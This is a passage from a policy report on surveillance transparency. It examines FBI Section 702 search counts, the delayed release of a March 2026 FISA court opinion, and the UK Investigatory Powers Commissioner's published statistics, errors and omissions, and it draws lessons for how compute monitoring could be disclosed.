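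A smaller distortion is more plausible. RISAA made ordinary searches slower and more closely supervised, but the filter still required no form and no lawyer. The Justice Department told PCLOB of anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff may be reading through the data by hand instead of searching it. Someone working that way would find a clickable list of contacts very convenient. No one has shown that it happened, but some activity may have moved from searches that the FBI counted to searches that it did not, which would make the decline look steeper than it was.

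The Brennan Center also considers the 2025 totals for the FBI, the NSA and the CIA incomplete because all three reportedly use similar tools. That claim is harder to check because it relies on press accounts of a March 2026 FISC ruling, which the privacy group EPIC is suing to obtain. According to The American Prospect (2026), the ruling told agencies to re-engineer their filters.

PCLOB's staff, who issued their report without a board vote, welcome the drop in unnecessary searches but fear that paperwork, repeated audits and the threat of discipline are also stopping agents from running searches that could reveal a threat. Witnesses told DOJ OIG much the same, and several had heard colleagues call the penalties for improper searches "FISA jail". But none of the witnesses who run searches admitted to being reluctant, so the evidence is second-hand. Witnesses also noted that many searches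 find nothing, which makes a long form harder to justify even for an agent who isn't afraid of punishment.

Recent figures suggest that any chilling effect has limits. The 2,275 searches reported for the autumn of 2024 equal 41% of that year's total, which may be a sign that agents were searching more again within months of RISAA, although the quarterly figure may contain duplicates. PCLOB also reports that sensitive searches, which cover subjects such as politicians, journalists and religious organisations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Some of these need the FBI deputy director's personal approval, so fearful agents would probably avoid them most. The totals don't show whether one large investigation caused the rise.

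Opponents of a warrant requirement say the disputed count, a few thousand searches a year, proves that the internal controls work. Just Security replies that if the number is that low, the government can no longer argue that warrant applications would overwhelm the courts.

### What any count can miss

An action is counted in a published total only if officials recognise that it fits the definition and their systems record it. Published counts of compute monitoring could leave actions out for the same reason. A regulator might count the formal record requests it sends to cloud providers while its staff obtain customer lists through unlogged phone calls. If the regulator then made formal requests harder to approve, staff might phone more often. The published total would fall, and the public might wrongly conclude that the regulator was asking for less information.

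Disclosing a known gap next to the number would at least warn readers. ODNI did this for two of its new FBI figures for 2025, the 3,934 terms tied to investigations and the 786 meant to protect someone. It noted under the table that both leave out test searches and searches by staff who were unsure whether they were protecting someone. But ODNI put no note about the filter under the same table in April 2026, more than a year after the Justice Department told the court that the filter ran queries.

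## Does the legal duty to release court opinions work?

Outsiders know about the FBI's uncounted searches largely because a federal statute required ODNI to release the FISC's March 2025 opinion. The duty worked in 2025, when ODNI released four of the court's opinions, two of them refusals. In 2026 the government kept that year's opinion secret past the deadline, while Congress argued over the power the opinion concerned. So far nobody outside the executive branch has been able to make the government comply.

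### What the statute covers

Section 402 of the USA FREEDOM Act, now 50 U.S.C. § 1872, created the duty in 2015. It applies to every decision, order or opinion of the FISC or its appeals court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, that includes "a significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law".

Congress singled out one phrase, "specific selection term", which means the name, account, address or similar identifier that limits which records the government can demand. It probably did so because of the Act's history. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, the phone records order that became public in 2013 was part of a programme that covered all the major telephone companies and had run in secret for nearly a decade. The public could not read the opinions that had allowed it.

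The Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, reviews each significant opinion for declassification. The director must then "make publicly available to the greatest extent practicable" whatever the review allows, and can meet this duty by releasing a redacted version.

The director can also waive release of a particular opinion if secrecy is necessary to protect national security or properly classified sources and methods. The director must then publish an unclassified statement, written by the Attorney General, that summarises the significant interpretation and, as far as national security permits, describes the context and the laws the court relied on. The statement must make clear that the Attorney General wrote it and that it is not part of the court's opinion.

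The government therefore cannot lawfully keep a significant opinion completely secret forever. But the officials who apply the statute have a stake in the result. The director oversees the agencies whose conduct the judge may have criticised, and the Attorney General's department argued the case.

Section 1872 also leaves open who decides whether an interpretation is significant. In practice the executive branch does, and if officials consider an opinion routine, outsiders may never learn that it exists. ODNI's yearly counts are a partial check. ODNI reported three Section 702 orders for 2025 and has released the opinions behind all three. But it also reported 278 probable-cause orders, and readers can't tell how many contained a new interpretation of the law.

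### 180 days from what?

The 2015 Act set no deadline for the review, but RISAA added one in April 2024. The review must now finish "as soon as practicable" and no later than 180 days after it begins.

Those words set a deadline for the review but not for publication. The deadline runs from the start of the review, and no provision sets a date for starting it. Congress set a stricter rule for its own access, requiring the Justice Department to give the relevant committees a classified copy of a significant opinion within 45 days of the court's decision.

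Most accounts of the rule simplify the statute, which sets a deadline for reviewing opinions. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, writes that the government must make significant opinions public within 180 days. Ron Wyden's office describes a duty to declassify within that time. According to VPNLab.io (2026), in *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling*, the administration promises in its public documentation to review rulings for release "within 180 days of issuance". This deadline is also for the review, but the clock starts earlier than it does under the statute.

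These distinctions in wording matter when officials want to delay. A government acting in good faith would have little use for them, because once it has finished a review, it has little left to do except publish.

### The releases of 2025

The table compares the four 2025 releases with the March 2026 opinion. Most of the dates come from ODNI's announcements and Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*.

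| What the court decided | Date of decision | Date of release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused a classified surveillance technique | January 2025 | July 11, 2025 | 161 to 191 |
| Refused the drug certification | February 20, 2025 | August 19, 2025 | 180 |
| Renewed the existing certifications | March 18, 2025 | September 12, 2025 | 178 |
| Approved the amended drug certification | April 9, 2025 | August 19, 2025 | 132 |
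| Renewed the certifications again | March 17, 2026 | None by December 5, 2026 | 263 so far |

In 2025 ODNI released one opinion on the last day of the 180-day limit, counted from the court's decision, and another two days before the limit. Those dates are hard to explain unless officials were working to a deadline that began with the decision. They also suggest that the 180-day limit influenced officials more than the instruction to finish "as soon as practicable".

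ODNI (2025) released the court's February 20 refusal to approve the NSA's and CIA's rules on Americans' information, along with the later approval and the agencies' procedures for targeting, handling and searching the data. The documents gave the public a rare look at the court overruling the government, including what the judge had objected to and what the agencies then changed. They are much better evidence of the court's independence than a count of refusals, but they also show its limits, since the agencies needed only seven weeks to win approval.

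The public learned all this too late to influence the result. By August 19 the amended certification had been in force for more than four months.

The renewal opinion, released in September, contained the account of the FBI's filter. In announcing it, ODNI (2025) also disclosed that the FISC had appointed outside advisers to assess how the government's interpretations in the drug case would affect the procedures for the other certifications. Outsiders could not have learned from ODNI's statistics that judges who usually hear only the government's side had asked someone else to examine its argument.

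ODNI released the opinion that day under section 1872 and the rules for handling data under a different provision, but no law required it to release the targeting and querying procedures, which it published as a matter of policy. Those procedures define what counts as a search for an American, so a future director could lawfully publish a ruling about such searches and withhold the procedures the judge was discussing.

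The opinion on the FBI's classified technique, which ODNI (2025) released in July, was less informative. Readers could learn the legal standard but could not judge how intrusive the technique would have been, because its nature stayed secret.

### The opinion of March 17, 2026

The FISC renewed the certifications for another year on March 17, 2026, but objected to the tools analysts use to filter the data. Almost everything the public knows about the objection comes from anonymous sources, lawmakers and a set of talking points.

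Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) summarised a *New York Times* report. An analyst might look up a foreign target and then narrow the results to one American's messages. According to the *Times*, the judge held that this second step counts as a search for the American, subject to all the restrictions on such searches, and told the agencies to rebuild the tools. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm those details, but it obtained the administration's unclassified talking points, which were milder and vaguer. In them, the administration said that the proposed approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies", and that the government had until April 16 to correct the problems or appeal.

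The government decided to appeal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026). VPNLab.io reports that Senator Alex Padilla later said the appeal covers the parts of the ruling that limit the filtering tools.

The Brennan Center, also relying on press reports, wrote that the FBI had been using another filter similar to the one it had switched off, this time apparently with the Justice Department's approval. If so, the judge may have rejected a legal interpretation that the department's lawyers had accepted in good faith, which would be a different kind of failure from agents ignoring rules they understood. Wyden (2026) told fellow senators that the opinion describes "serious abuses" that affect Americans' rights. The talking points and Wyden's letter could both fairly describe parts of the opinion, and outsiders have no way to decide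 between them.

Congress received its classified copy of the opinion in April, within the 45-day deadline. Section 702 was about to expire, and Senator Ron Wyden wanted the Senate to require the opinion's release before it voted on a renewal. He argued in the Congressional Record (2026) that the government already had to declassify the opinion, so his proposal changed only the timing. The Intercept (2026) reports that Wyden settled for a letter from Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, who lead the Senate intelligence committee, and that Congress extended Section 702 by 45 days. In the letter, which Wyden's office published in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), Cotton and Warner wrote that a declassification review was already under way and that they expected the government to finish it and release the opinion within 15 days.

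The government missed that date, May 15. The request was ambitious, since May 15 was day 59 and even the fastest release of 2025 took more than twice as long. The letter making the request also had no legal force. But without the release, senators prepared to vote on Section 702 while the public could not read the latest ruling on it. On June 3 Wyden told colleagues that they could read a classified letter about the court's findings in a secure Senate office. Senators who read it could use it to decide their vote but could not explain their reasons to constituents.

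The duty to release court opinions did not lapse when Section 702 did on June 12. As the Congressional Research Service explains, Congress had scheduled only Title VII of FISA for repeal, and the release duty, section 1872, is in Title VI.

In July Todd Blanche, now the Attorney General, answered "Yes" to a written question about whether he would declassify the opinion by the 180-day deadline. Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence over the summer, wrote before his confirmation only that the government was "working arduously to expeditiously declassify" the ruling. The deadline was September 13, and the government released nothing.

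Clayton's remark is the closest thing to an official explanation. In an October letter, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff asked Clayton and Blanche to explain the delay and name the officials responsible by November 6. According to VPNLab.io, the White House, ODNI and the Justice Department did not answer questions from *WIRED*, which first reported the letter.

The appeal might explain the delay. Lawfare's *Intelligence Surveillance & Privacy* describes how ODNI released two rulings on the FBI's searches together in October 2019, one by the FISC and one by the Court of Review. The FISC had issued its ruling about a year earlier, so the government seems to have waited for the appeal to finish. But Congress had not yet set the 180-day limit, and section 1872 makes no exception for rulings under appeal.

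Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law. The wording of the statute leaves the government one possible defence, that the 180-day limit runs from the start of the review. That defence fails if Cotton and Warner were right that the review was under way by April 30, because the limit would then have expired by October 27. For the government to be within the limit on December 5, the review must have started on or after June 8, more than five weeks after the two senators described it as in progress. The government could still argue that publication has no deadline, but it would then have to explain what it has been doing since the review ended.

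Nor does the waiver help, because the government can use it only by publishing the Attorney General's summary. No such summary had appeared.

The privacy group EPIC sued over the opinion on November 24, and nobody had reported a release by December 5. If the government withholds the opinion until the court's approval expires in March 2027, it will have stayed secret for the whole period of surveillance it authorised.

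### Who can enforce the duty?

Section 1872 sets no penalty for missing the deadline and gives nobody an express right to sue over it. People have sought opinions through Congress, the freedom of information law and the Constitution.

Congress should have considerable influence because it controls whether the surveillance power survives. Twenty-three organisations from across the political spectrum urged congressional leaders in October not to renew Section 702 while the administration withheld the ruling. That threat has been weaker than it looks because the court's existing approval allowed collection to continue after the June lapse. The government therefore lost little immediately by keeping the opinion secret. Lawmakers who value the surveillance may also be unwilling to let it end over a dispute about publication. Congress's bargaining position should improve as March approaches.

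The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records and sue if an agency refuses or fails to answer. In October 2026, EPIC asked ODNI for the March opinion, and it sued in federal court in Washington after getting no response. EPIC might win without getting the opinion. Its complaint challenges ODNI's failure to respond, so a judge could order an answer without ordering release, and the Act allows agencies to withhold properly classified material. Still, the government would have to give a court its reasons, which it has not given to the senators or the press. The case could also show whether a judge would press the government harder because of the missed deadline.

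In an earlier lawsuit, EFF sought significant opinions that the FISC had issued before the USA FREEDOM Act became law in June 2015. The statute covers "each" significant opinion "issued" by the court and gives no starting date, so EFF could read it as including old opinions, while the government read it as applying only to new ones. In March 2019 a federal court denied EFF's request, which, in Mackey's view, weakened a key provision of the Act. The ruling left the release of the older opinions largely to the government's discretion. Those opinions matter because they come from the years when the court was secretly approving bulk collection.

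The ACLU tried to bypass the statute by arguing that the First Amendment gives the public a right to read the FISC's legal opinions, with only the redactions needed to serve compelling government interests. In November 2013 it asked the FISC for the opinions behind the bulk collection of Americans' data, including records of their internet use. After years of litigation, the Court of Review decided that it had no jurisdiction to hear an appeal based on such a right. The ACLU asked the Court of Review to reconsider in October 2020, and the judges ordered the group to show why the court had authority to hear the case.

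The ACLU, whose lawyers included former Solicitor General Theodore Olson, then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The justices declined in 2021, as the ACLU reported in *Supreme Court Declines to Hear First Amendment Challenge to Secrecy*, and did not rule on whether the right exists. Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Sotomayor. According to Reason's *Secret Surveillance Warrants Remain Secret*, the Justice Department argued that only the executive branch may release the opinions because they are classified, and Gorsuch was sceptical that courts have no say over their own rulings.

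The duty therefore depends heavily on the willingness of the officials who must carry it out. Lawmakers writing a similar duty for compute monitoring could easily fix some of these weaknesses. They could set a deadline for publication itself, counted from the date of the decision, and name a body that may ask a court to enforce the duty. They could also require the government to publish a summary automatically whenever it misses the deadline. Officials could still redact sensitive facts under all of these changes.

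### Do redacted opinions mislead readers or expose methods?

In February 2013, several senators asked the FISC to write public summaries of its important rulings. The court replied in March that this would be difficult because its legal reasoning depends closely on secret facts, and a version without them might mislead readers about what the judge decided, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FISA Court Says It Cannot Easily Summarize Opinions*. The *New York Times* disclosed the letters that June, while the court was still considering a request to release them.

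The objection is strongest against the summaries that section 1872 allows in place of an opinion, because a summary by the Attorney General would leave out facts and come from one side of the case. It is weaker against redacted opinions. In September 2025 ODNI explained that many of its redactions covered specific targets, techniques and technology, while the legal analysis was unclassified. Officials had evidently separated the two well enough for a reader to follow how the FBI's filter worked and why lawyers considered it a search. The refused technique from January 2025 better illustrates the court's worry, because a reader who doesn't know what the FBI wanted to do can easily imagine something much worse or much more harmless.

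Released opinions have revealed serious problems even when heavily redacted. *Wyden Statement on New Revelations About Spying on Americans*, from Ron Wyden's office, pointed out that the ruling released in October 2019 showed the FBI could count its searches for Americans, although it had claimed it could not. This undermined an excuse for leaving the FBI out of the published statistics. Congress had renewed Section 702 the year before without making the FBI account for all those searches. *Government Releases New Court Opinions Highlighting Further Abuse of Warrantless FISA Surveillance* reports that two other opinions, which the ACLU called heavily redacted, revealed that officials had used Section 702 data to look into a sitting state judge.

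Opinions can also help the government's case. The FISC noted in its March 2025 ruling that the FBI's reforms seemed to be improving its compliance with the rules on searches. This assessment is more credible from a judge who had reviewed the violations than from the FBI.

Releasing an opinion can endanger intelligence methods, but the risk depends on what the opinion reveals. ODNI warns that targets could change their behaviour to avoid detection if they knew about sources and methods. That is a good reason to hide which companies or technologies the agencies rely on for collection, but a poor reason to hide how an analyst filters messages the agencies already hold. Learning about a drop-down list of contacts wouldn't help a foreign suspect keep messages out of the database. The reported objections in the March 2026 ruling concern the same kind of internal tool. The opinion may also contain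 facts about collection that deserve protection, but the government could redact those, as it did a year earlier.

No released opinion discussed here is known to have helped a target escape, but this is only modestly reassuring because the agencies would probably keep any such case secret. The agencies nevertheless treat the danger as manageable in their own procedure. Before the September 2025 release, ODNI consulted the Justice Department, the FBI, the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center about what to withhold. It also checked that nobody had used redactions to hide violations of the law or prevent embarrassment. But outsiders have to trust the executive branch to judge its own motives.

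Keeping an opinion secret can mislead people too. The intelligence agencies' March 2026 fact sheets give the FBI's compliance rate as 98.9% but, as VPNLab.io notes, do not mention the court's findings. The agencies may have written them before the judge ruled. Even so, people reading them during the debate in Congress had no sign that facts were missing, such as the black bars in a redacted opinion.

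## What does the UK commissioner publish?

In Britain, an outsider, Investigatory Powers Commissioner Sir Brian Leveson, writes a single document that contains much of the record of secret surveillance. Americans have to piece together their own country's record from government statistics and whichever court opinions the government releases.

IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) came out on December 16, 2025. It contains counts for most powers, the purposes officials gave, the errors they made and the main problems found in 393 inspections. The report for 2025 came out on October 29, 2026, as Martin reported in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices, watchdog says* (2026).

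### What section 234 requires

Section 234 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the commissioner's yearly report to the Prime Minister to include statistics, such as how many warrants the authorities issued and how many the Judicial Commissioners considered and approved. The report must also cover the results of using investigatory powers, the safeguards for lawyers' and journalists' confidential material, errors, and the commissioner's own resources. Of these duties, the commissioner's office (IPCO) has done least to fulfil the one on results. Its 2024 report has case studies but no count of arrests, convictions or foiled plots.

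The Prime Minister must publish the report and lay it before Parliament with a statement of whether any part has been left out, according to the Act's text in the database of GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight. After consulting the commissioner, the Prime Minister may withhold material if publishing it would damage the public interest, national security, the fight against serious crime, the country's economic wellbeing or the work of the bodies the commissioner oversees. The commissioner cannot veto these cuts, but because of the statement, the Prime Minister cannot make them without Parliament knowing.

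Starmer (2025), then Prime Minister, told Parliament that the 2024 report contained nothing too sensitive to publish. In previous years the commissioner had put some sensitive details in a separate letter to the Prime Minister, but Leveson wrote that this had not been necessary for 2024. The Prime Minister's assurance covers only the report as submitted, and IPCO checks it for sensitive facts before submitting it. If IPCO leaves a fact out at that stage, the Prime Minister has no exclusion to declare.

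### Thirteen refusals

In 2024, public authorities obtained 363,656 warrants and authorisations across all powers, and Judicial Commissioners refused 13 applications. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.004%, but this is not a meaningful refusal rate because the commissioners never considered most of those cases.

About 95% of the total, or 345,567, were authorisations for communications data, which records who contacted whom, when and where, but not the content. IPCO's staff decide most of these applications. The intelligence agencies handle national security cases outside IPCO, and the police approve the most urgent requests themselves. Directed surveillance, such as secretly watching someone in public, accounted for another 7,157 authorisations and also doesn't need a commissioner's approval.

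IPCO lists refusals separately for the powers where a commissioner can block an application. Grouping its figures gives the following.

| | Considered | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking phones and computers | 3,036 | 8 | 0.26% |
| Intercepting messages and calls | 3,059 | 1 | 0.03% |
| Holding large sets of personal data | 159 | 1 | 0.63% |
| Keeping confidential legal material | 144 | 3 | 2.08% |
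| Other powers | 817 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 7,215 | 13 | 0.18% |

The proper denominator is therefore about 7,200, which makes the refusal rate roughly fifty times higher. The rate also varies widely between powers. Commissioners refused about one in 3,000 interception warrants, but one in 48 requests to keep material protected by lawyer-client confidentiality.

The number of refusals also does not show how often commissioners questioned an application. In 93 cases they asked the authority for clarification, and in most of these the authority supplied enough information or revised the application so that they could approve it.

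IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) presents the small number of refusals as a sign that authorities prepare their applications carefully and that the commissioners are rigorous. That may be true, but commissioners who approved almost everything without reading it would also refuse few applications.

In October 2024 IPCO cut the number of Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13, each working 80 days a year. At 2024 levels, each would have to make about seven of these decisions per working day, in addition to other duties. That allows roughly an hour per decision, probably enough to read an application closely but not to check its facts independently. In IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* (2025), Leveson called the combination of more applications and limited resources a persistent concern.

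### 29,129 returned applications

For communications data, IPCO publishes a fuller set of outcomes. Its staff can authorise an application, reject it or return it for the applicant to rework.

| | Decisions | Returned | Share | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 223,322 | 23,596 | 10.6% | 244 | 0.11% |
| 2021 | 242,535 | 20,244 | 8.3% | 282 | 0.12% |
| 2022 | 266,755 | 21,529 | 8.1% | 100 | 0.04% |
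| 2023 | 295,904 | 22,688 | 7.7% | 117 | 0.04% |
| 2024 | 320,539 | 29,129 | 9.1% | 65 | 0.02% |

In 2024 the staff found fault with one application in eleven, but they returned about 450 for every one they rejected. Anyone who saw only the rejections would conclude that the staff approved almost every application.

The two figures can also move in opposite directions, as they did between 2023 and 2024, when rejections fell by 44% and returns rose by 28%. IPCO calls the rise in returns slight, although returns grew three times as fast as applications. IPCO suggests that applications have become more complex and that the law now treats more kinds of information as communications data. If so, returns may have risen because of harder applications rather than stricter staff.

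The most common reason for returning an application was that it did not show the data was necessary. Staff recorded this reason 8,320 times, up from 4,471 the year before, but IPCO refined how it records reasons in 2024, which may account for part of the increase. Other reasons were more technical, such as problems with dates and times.

IPCO does not publish how many of the returned applications were eventually approved, or explain why applicants withdrew 8,558 applications before a decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often its scrutiny stopped the authorities from getting data and how often it only improved their applications. A compute regulator whose record requests needed outside approval would have the same reason to publish returns and withdrawals alongside refusals.

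### Purposes and protected professions

The authorities also report why they wanted communications data. In 2024 they cited preventing or detecting crime 267,162 times, preventing death or injury 54,303 times and national security 10,734 times. Drug offences made up about a third of the crime entries. Most of these requests were for police work, including searches for missing or suicidal people, though the total alone might suggest mass spying. ODNI publishes no comparable breakdown of its Section 702 targets.

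IPCO counts requests that involve doctors, lawyers, journalists, members of legislatures and ministers of religion, because their contacts may be confidential. Its charts for 2024 add up to 871 authorisations. Most arose because the professional was a victim of crime, such as a member of Parliament who had received threatening calls. Without that explanation, readers might assume the police were investigating the professionals.

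A Judicial Commissioner must approve any attempt to identify a journalist's source through communications data. IPCO reports 11 of these applications for 2024 in its text but 13 in a table. It describes the five that came from the police and other bodies outside the intelligence agencies. In one case, an anonymous caller had told a journalist where to find an explosive device, and investigators wanted the journalist's incoming call records. IPCO treated the caller as a journalistic source, though the caller might have been a criminal passing on a warning, so a commissioner had to decide whether to approve the application. In another case, someone had offered to sell a publication personal data that appeared to be stolen.

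These accounts help readers judge whether the intrusion was reasonable. But IPCO does not describe the remaining applications, which presumably came from the intelligence agencies, or another 106 made under other powers to identify sources. The published cases may be easier to defend than the rest.

### Errors and the people they affect

IPCO relies mainly on public authorities to report their own errors, although its inspectors also look for unreported ones. Under the rules in force in 2024, an authority that obtained communications data by mistake had to tell IPCO within five working days.

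An error is serious in law if it has caused someone significant prejudice or harm. The commissioner must tell that person about the error if doing so is in the public interest. Therefore, if the police obtain someone's data by mistake but cause no significant harm, that person will normally never hear about it.

In 2024 the intelligence agencies reported 333 errors, up from 222. Police forces, other bodies and telecommunications companies made 1,730 errors in obtaining communications data, equal to 0.5% of all authorisations for such data. IPCO investigated nine of these as potentially serious, decided that none met the test, and informed nobody.

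One of the nine began when a helpline alerted the police to a caller it was worried about. A member of police staff selected the wrong time zone in the data request, so officers went to the wrong address to check on the caller. In a child grooming investigation, police relied on an incomplete internet address and questioned the occupants of a home unconnected with the suspect. IPCO found no significant harm in either case. Some people would consider being questioned about child grooming harmful in itself, so the absence of serious errors partly reflects how high IPCO sets the threshold for harm.

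Other years had serious errors. Jacques (2022), in *Report published on use of covert powers*, counted four cases of significant harm among 29 investigations in 2020. IPCO found two serious errors in 2023, one involving the seizure of migrants' phones and the other a wrongful arrest. The report for 2025 records four serious errors, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

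IPCO's explanations help readers tell whether a rise in errors is a good or a bad sign. MI5's errors involving bulk personal datasets, large collections of information mostly about people of no intelligence interest, rose from 43 to 113. Most were typing mistakes that MI5 found because it had begun auditing its staff's written reasons more thoroughly. The National Crime Agency's errors in handling intercepted material rose from 18 to 47. A search for old problems explains some of that increase, but IPCO also found poor training and staff who did not follow guidance. Leveson raised the matter with the agency's head because the errors showed no sign of falling.

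Telecommunications companies caused 360 of the 1,730 communications data errors. The commissioner cannot declare any of these serious, because the legal definition covers only mistakes by public authorities, even though a police visit to the wrong house is just as distressing when a company made the mistake. A 2024 amendment partly addresses this by requiring companies to report personal data breaches to IPCO and allowing people affected by serious breaches to be told.

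The report for 2025 describes more damaging mistakes. Martin writes that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, wrongly linked members of the public to terrorism because an unnamed internet application worked in an unusual way. On five occasions, officers stopped people at ports or airports, copied their devices and took their biometric data. IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. IPCO disclosed the consequences but did not name the application, so the public could see the harm without learning how to exploit the weakness.

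### What the inspectors found

Some of IPCO's findings resemble a released court opinion, because they explain a disputed rule and who was right about it. Under a code of practice in force from 2018, authorities should not invite telecommunications companies to disclose communications data voluntarily under exemptions from data protection law. MI5 had made arrangements with companies that could lead to such disclosures. MI5 and GCHQ both argued that no exemption was necessary because published statutes already informed customers that a company might share their data. Leveson called it "wholly unrealistic" to expect customers to learn this from complex legislation, and ruled that both agencies had made an error.

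But Leveson accepted that following the rule strictly would be unworkable, because an agency often can't know in advance whether a company holds communications data. The government removed the rule in June 2025, six months before the public could read Leveson's conclusion.

The commissioner also publishes findings about failures that warrant counts would not reveal. The housing ministry hired contractors to gather information about unsafe cladding on buildings. The contractors used intermediaries with a false cover story to obtain information from 17 people, who did not know the government was behind the questions. The ministry had no policies for using covert sources, and none of its officials had the power to authorise them. The ministry has since limited itself to open-source research.

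Annual reports also let readers follow a problem from one year to the next. IPCO's 2024 report disclosed that MI5 and GCHQ could not find "a considerable number" of USB sticks, laptops and similar devices, some of which might hold top secret material. Most of the devices had encryption or a PIN. In the next report, according to Martin, GCHQ put its losses "in the thousands", and Leveson criticised how long it had taken to investigate. The 2024 report's wording had given readers little reason to suspect losses on that scale. GCHQ told Martin that its tracking system had been inadequate and that it had acted on all the recommendations.

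### Late and inconsistent figures

Leveson submitted the 2024 report on July 24, 2025, and the government published it 145 days later. Section 234 sets no deadline for the Prime Minister to publish it. The publication dates in IPCO's *Annual Reports* show that the 2023 report appeared almost 17 months after the year ended. The 2025 report took ten months, the fastest so far, but ODNI published its figures for the same year in three.

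The numbers also look more exact than they are. IPCO first gave the total for 2023 as just under 360,000 authorisations, then reduced it to 337,615 after finding signs of double counting and inconsistent reporting in the authorities' returns for 2022 and 2023. Measured against the corrected figure, the use of covert powers grew by 8% in 2024, rather than by about 1%.

The correction may be incomplete. In IPCO's table of purposes, the number of communications data authorisations to fight crime falls by 15% between 2023 and 2024, although the total for all purposes, given elsewhere in the report, rises by 8%. The purposes for 2023 add up to 385,142, about a fifth more than the number of authorisations. Authorisations with several purposes can't fully explain the excess, because the purposes for 2024 add up to less than the number of authorisations. Some double counting probably remains in the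 2023 column.

IPCO also has two sources for communications data figures. Its own case records contain 291,345 authorisations for 2024, while the questionnaires it collects from public authorities give 345,567. The second figure should be higher because it includes cases that never pass through IPCO. But IPCO does not explain the difference of about 54,000, and warns that the authorities keep records in different ways.

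The figures for 2025 differ on how much use rose. EconoTimes reports 316,961 applications that IPCO authorised, up 9% from the corresponding figure for 2024, and 346,998 authorisations overall, up 0.4%. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, told a conference in November 2026 that there had been more than 350,000, which matches neither figure.

IPCO publicly admits mistakes. In a notice in its *Correspondence*, IPCO explains that a chart of applications from mid-2025 left many out because of a data processing error, and links to a corrected version.

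### Secret notices and other omissions

The 2024 report does not include the number of secret notices that ministers serve on technology companies. A national security notice orders a telecommunications company to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security. A technical capability notice requires a company to maintain the technical means to comply with future warrants. A Judicial Commissioner must approve both kinds of notice.

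IPCO will neither confirm nor deny that any national security notices exist, though it is satisfied that officials have suitable policies for operating them. It mentions Apple's legal challenge over technical capability notices but does not confirm that Apple received one. A tribunal confirmed that Apple had in November 2026, according to Keenan and Basri (2026) in *The Ticker Tape*. IPCO's table of refusals has no row for either kind of notice, so the 13 refusals it lists don't show whether a commissioner has ever blocked one. The omission is relevant to compute monitoring, which would also place confidential duties on companies.

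IPCO also does not disclose whether the intelligence agencies have used their power to keep datasets containing health records. It reports only that it found no breach of the safeguards, so readers can't tell whether the agencies followed the rules or never used the power.

Freedom of information requests are unlikely to fill these gaps. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 added IPCO to the security bodies whose information is absolutely exempt from the UK's freedom of information law. The exemption covers material from or relating to IPCO, even if another public authority holds it, and officials do not have to show that releasing it would cause harm. Leveson says the change does not alter the aim of being as open as possible.

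Individuals have also struggled to learn about errors in their own cases. In 2023 a man named Horsfall asked whether anyone had told IPCO about errors in how his calls with his lawyers were disclosed to police. IPCO would neither confirm nor deny it, and in 2024 a court refused him permission to challenge that response.

### What authorities kept from the commissioner

IPCO's findings depend on what the authorities let it see. During a November 2023 inspection of the Foreign Office, IPCO learned of documents that officials had cited in applications to authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful. The ministry refused to provide them, the first time any public authority had denied the commissioner a document. On July 3, 2024 the Foreign Secretary upheld the refusal, arguing that the documents fell outside IPCO's remit and that a summary was enough.

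The refusal mattered particularly because Judicial Commissioners do not approve these authorisations, so inspection is the main independent check on them. Ministers issued 92 such authorisations in 2024. After a change of government, Leveson formally demanded the documents under a legal power to compel disclosure, and the new Foreign Secretary handed them over in September 2024.

IPCO could challenge that refusal because the applications mentioned the documents. It is in a weaker position when an authority gives it false information. *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (Starmer, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the High Court concluded that MI5 had misled both the commissioner and the courts in a case about the informant Agent X. IPCO left the case out of its 2024 report because it had done no inspections on it that year. The commissioner can also report outside the annual cycle, and IPCO's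 *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) announced findings of serious and systemic failures in MI5's conduct.

An authority can also fail to tell the commissioner about an operation. Computer Weekly's *Northern Ireland police kept inspectors in dark over surveillance of journalists* reports that the force told IPCO about two covert operations against journalists, in 2018 and 2023, only in 2025, after they had become public. IPCO wrote in its 2024 report that its inspections of powers other than communications data had found no concerns about the handling of journalistic material, but the police had not yet told the inspectors about either operation at the time of that year's inspections.

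## Do exact figures help people evade monitoring?

American and British officials defend many of the gaps in their published figures by saying that targets would use the missing facts to avoid surveillance. This is a serious argument. Suppose a terrorist group is choosing between two messaging services, and one reports no surveillance orders last year while the other reports 300. The group can guess which service is safer without knowing whom the orders named. If the first service then reports four orders after years of none, the group learns roughly when the government began collecting from that service, and can leave before investigators find its accounts.

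A company can also use exact figures to estimate its odds of being caught. If it learns that inspectors visited two of a hundred similar sites last year, it may decide that hiding something is worth the risk. If it had to guess, it might be more careful.

Facts that are harmless alone can be revealing in combination. The US government already publishes the national total of national security letters, so if every company but one published its exact figure, anyone could work out the last company's by subtraction. This part of the argument is hard to refute, because an official can admit that a number is harmless and still object that somebody might combine it with others. It is also hard to limit, since almost any fact could reveal something when combined with the right others.

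### What American companies may publish

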